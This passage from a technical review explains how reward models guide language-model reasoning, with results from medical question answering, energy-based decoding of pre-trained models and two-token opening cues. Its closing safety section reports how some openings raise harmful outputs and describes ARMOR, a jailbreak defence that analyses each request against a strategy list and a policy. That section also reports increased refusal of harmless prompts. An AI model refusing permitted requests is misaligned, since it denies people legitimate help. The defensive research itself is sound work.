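$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Here r is the score, q₁ is the success rate of the model that generated the training rollouts, and q₂ is the success rate of the model being guided. If r is 0.7, q₁ is 0.6 and q₂ is 0.3, the total error is 0.4, of which 0.1 comes from the scorer's error in estimating q₁ and 0.3 from the change of model. More training data can reduce only the first part. In the paper's tests with a weak rollout model, scores were too high, especially on visual mathematics problems unlike the training data.

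A scorer trained to judge correctness avoids the second part, but it can still misjudge steps in an unfamiliar style.

### A medical scorer for several base models

Sohn, Sternal and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning*, trained a scorer of this kind for medical questions. A program cannot check a medical claim as it can check arithmetic, so the scorer uses textbooks, clinical guidelines and other reference works. *Med-PRM*, an earlier scorer that also used retrieved documents, scored only finished solutions. It improved base models by up to 13.5% and raised models with about 8 billion parameters above 80% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

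To build the training data, Sohn and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each of 10,178 MedQA questions. A 235-billion-parameter teacher model, given the retrieved documents and the right answer, then labelled every step correct or incorrect. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the scorer, training it to predict these labels from the question, the steps so far and the documents.

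The method is a beam search that keeps four paths and samples 16 candidate next steps for each. For every candidate step, a retrieval system finds documents relevant to the question and the latest two steps. The scorer uses these documents, which the frozen base model is not given, to rate the candidate step between 0 and 1. A path's score is the sum of its step scores.

With guidance, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 81.9% on MedQA, a record for models of that size. A single solution was right 72.7% of the time. A majority vote over 64 solutions reached 76.7% when the base model itself could read retrieved documents. Across MedQA and six other medical benchmarks, guidance averaged 72.1% and that majority vote averaged 66.9%. Guidance beat the best alternative on each benchmark by 0.4 to 7.4 points.

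Two ablations help explain the gain. Replacing the trained scorer with the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct lowered MedQA accuracy to 76.7%, even with the same search and documents. Using the trained scorer only to choose among finished solutions gave at most 77.6%. Scoring during generation therefore added more than four points, whereas Cinquin and colleagues found no such benefit in mathematics. Retrieved evidence may make early scores more reliable, but the experiments did not test this directly.

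The scorer also worked with base models whose solutions it had not trained on. The table shows MedQA accuracy.

| Frozen base model | One solution | Majority vote of 64 | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.0% | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5% | 54.0% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% |
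| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.4% | 31.9% | 54.1% |

The smallest model gained the most, 25.7 points. This is good evidence that one scorer can guide several models, across two families and a sixteenfold range of sizes. But guidance makes the least practical sense for the smallest models, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model the scorer came from, is right 72.7% of the time by itself, well above the guided 0.5B and 1B models.

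Multiple-choice questions also favour selection, because even a weak model will sometimes propose the right option. On open-ended questions, a small model might never mention the right diagnosis.

The comparison with majority voting matches the number of candidates the base model samples, but not the total computation, because the scorer also has to process documents for up to 64 candidates at every step. To reduce retrieval, Sohn and colleagues trained a version to predict which steps need a search. They labelled a step as needing one if the documents changed the teacher's confidence by more than the median amount. This version could match the accuracy of constant retrieval with fewer searches.

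The baselines did not include a base model fine-tuned on the same questions, so the results show that guidance improves frozen models in medicine, but not whether it improves them more than fine-tuning would. The clearest advantage of guidance is easier maintenance, since a hospital could update the documents or replace the base model without retraining the other parts.

### Guiding pre-trained models

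The base models above had already learned to follow instructions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, guided models that had only learned to continue text, which often carry on from a question instead of answering it. Their method, energy-based decoding, scores whole responses:

1. The base model writes four responses, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward.
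2. The program cuts this response at a random point, and the base model writes a new ending.
3. The program accepts the new version if its reward is at least as high. Otherwise it accepts with probability e^{−3.5d}, where d is the drop in reward, measured in standard deviations of the first four rewards.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried 12 new endings.

A drop of 0.2 standard deviations gives an acceptance probability of 0.50. This is another Metropolis–Hastings update, and its long-run target is the distribution that Q♯ uses. The base model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the base model generates the new endings. Twelve updates may be too few to reach the target.

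The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the average time per question over three benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. The leading models of 2026 have largely solved MATH-500.

| Pre-trained model | Unguided | Guided | Seconds, unguided | Seconds, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.6% | 4.2% | 6 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0% | 3.2% | 8 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.8% | 72.0% | 10 | 94 |
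| Qwen3 8B | 69.0% | 79.2% | 12 | 128 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 36.6% | 70.4% | 28 | 626 |

Guidance took 8 to 22 times as long as ordinary decoding on these tasks, and 20 to 35 times as long on open-ended ones. Faster serving software would reduce the absolute times. The reward model's size had little effect on accuracy. With Qwen2.5 7B, reward models of 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters gave almost the same accuracy on MATH-500.

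Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how closely guided models resemble post-trained ones (those fine-tuned to follow instructions) by comparing which of 1,000 questions each answered correctly. Guidance raised the average correlation from 0.26 to 0.39, where 1 would mean success on exactly the same questions. The guided models became more like their post-trained counterparts but remained quite different from them. Some of the increase may reflect higher accuracy.

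Guidance helped little when the base model was weak at the task. With Llama 3 8B, guidance raised the share of MATH-500 responses with an answer in the required format from 3.2% to 28.5%, but few of those answers were right. A test with Llama 3.1 8B gives the best evidence that guidance and fine-tuning complement each other. Accuracy was 1.7% for the original model, 2.4% with guidance, 4.6% after fine-tuning on 10,000 varied examples and 15.0% with both.

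The experiments compared energy-based decoding with power sampling, which favours responses that are likely under the base model and uses no reward model. Power sampling was slower and usually less accurate, although both methods reached 79.2% on MATH-500 with Qwen3 8B. Best-of-n with the same reward model would have been a more informative baseline. Energy-based decoding generates the equivalent of about ten full responses, so best-of-10 would have been a fair comparison.

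### What two fixed tokens can do

A pre-trained model may need much less help than this to start reasoning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of each response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo 3 7B, the tokens were a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". For Qwen3 14B, they were "Alright" and a comma. The following benchmarks are too easy for the leading models of 2026.

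| Model and benchmark | No cue | Opening cue | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | about 87% |
| Qwen3 14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

Wang, Dravid and colleagues found the cue without using correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was likely to write and chose the one whose sampled answers to 30 training problems agreed most with one another. Reinforcement learning similarly raised the probability of the Olmo cue from 0.14 to 0.65, and it changed the model's later token choices much less.

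The cue made Olmo's responses 40% longer, but length does not explain the gain. The cue still helped when both versions had the same token limit, and some other openings produced even longer responses with lower accuracy. Ten openings with randomly chosen tokens scored between 27% and 47% on MATH-500.

The effect comes from associations in the training data. In one stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with "Okay". When Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that stage's data and retrained the model, its accuracy with a "Chicken" opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

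Without the cue, at least one of 16 Olmo samples was right on 94.0% of MATH-500 problems, and the cue raised this only to 95.4%. The cue mainly made correct solutions more frequent, as selection also does. Half of Olmo's correct responses began with the full stop and blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones, so a scorer could achieve much of its gain by choosing responses that begin this way.

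A control experiment could measure this by testing the same frozen model alone, with a cue, with guidance and with both, using equal computation for each. If guidance added little once the model had the cue, most of its apparent benefit would come from starting the solution in the right style. Another test could let the scorer choose only the first step. Energy-based decoding needs such a control because it raised Olmo's accuracy by about as much as the cue did, while using far more computation. But the two papers' figures are not directly comparable because their prompts and length limits differ.

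The control matters less for models that already reason reliably. The cue raised the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B from 92.1% to 93.7% on MATH-500 and had no effect on the version trained to think at length. However, an "Okay" cue raised the post-trained Qwen3 4B from 84.2% to 91.7% with its thinking mode off, but also roughly doubled the length of its responses. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama 3.1 8B.

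Fine-tuned baselines need similar care because their scores can depend heavily on the prompt. After reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt format from its training and 54.3% with another. Adding a cue to the second prompt raised accuracy to 92.4%. When a guided model scores higher than a fine-tuned one, as in the Universal Reasoner experiments, part of the gap could therefore come from a prompt that suits the guided model better. Researchers can check for this by trying several prompts with both models.

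### Safety

Openings also affect how base models respond to harmful requests. On 200 unsafe prompts, Olmo 3 7B gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time after its reasoning cue and 42.4% of the time after "Okay" with different spacing and punctuation.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, used step scores to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to analyse each request in three steps:

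1. Identify any jailbreak strategy, using a list of known strategies in the system prompt.
2. Work out what the user really wants.
3. Check that intent against a safety policy.

The model then answers or refuses. To train a PRM, Zhao and colleagues sampled several versions of each step and had GPT-4o score them against the known strategy, intent and safety judgement. During generation, the PRM guides blockwise selection, where each block is one step of the analysis.

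On the prompts that were hardest for ARMOR, the fine-tuned model responded safely 74% of the time without selection and 92% with a budget of 16 samples. Both step-by-step search and best-of-n improved safety, so the result does not show that selecting at each step was necessary.

Most of ARMOR's overall safety comes from fine-tuning. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the original Qwen model complied with 78.4% of harmful requests. Giving it the strategy list and the policy without training lowered this to 43.4%, while the fine-tuned model complied with 0.3%. However, developers can update the list without retraining the model. After they added four new kinds of attack to it, none of those attacks succeeded.

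Fine-tuning also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The fine-tuned model answered 86.0% of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, compared with 96.8% for the original model. The experiment with step scores used only harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether selection makes this over-refusal worse. ARMOR's PRM guides a model that Zhao and colleagues had trained to write these three steps, so its results provide little evidence about guiding an unmodified model.
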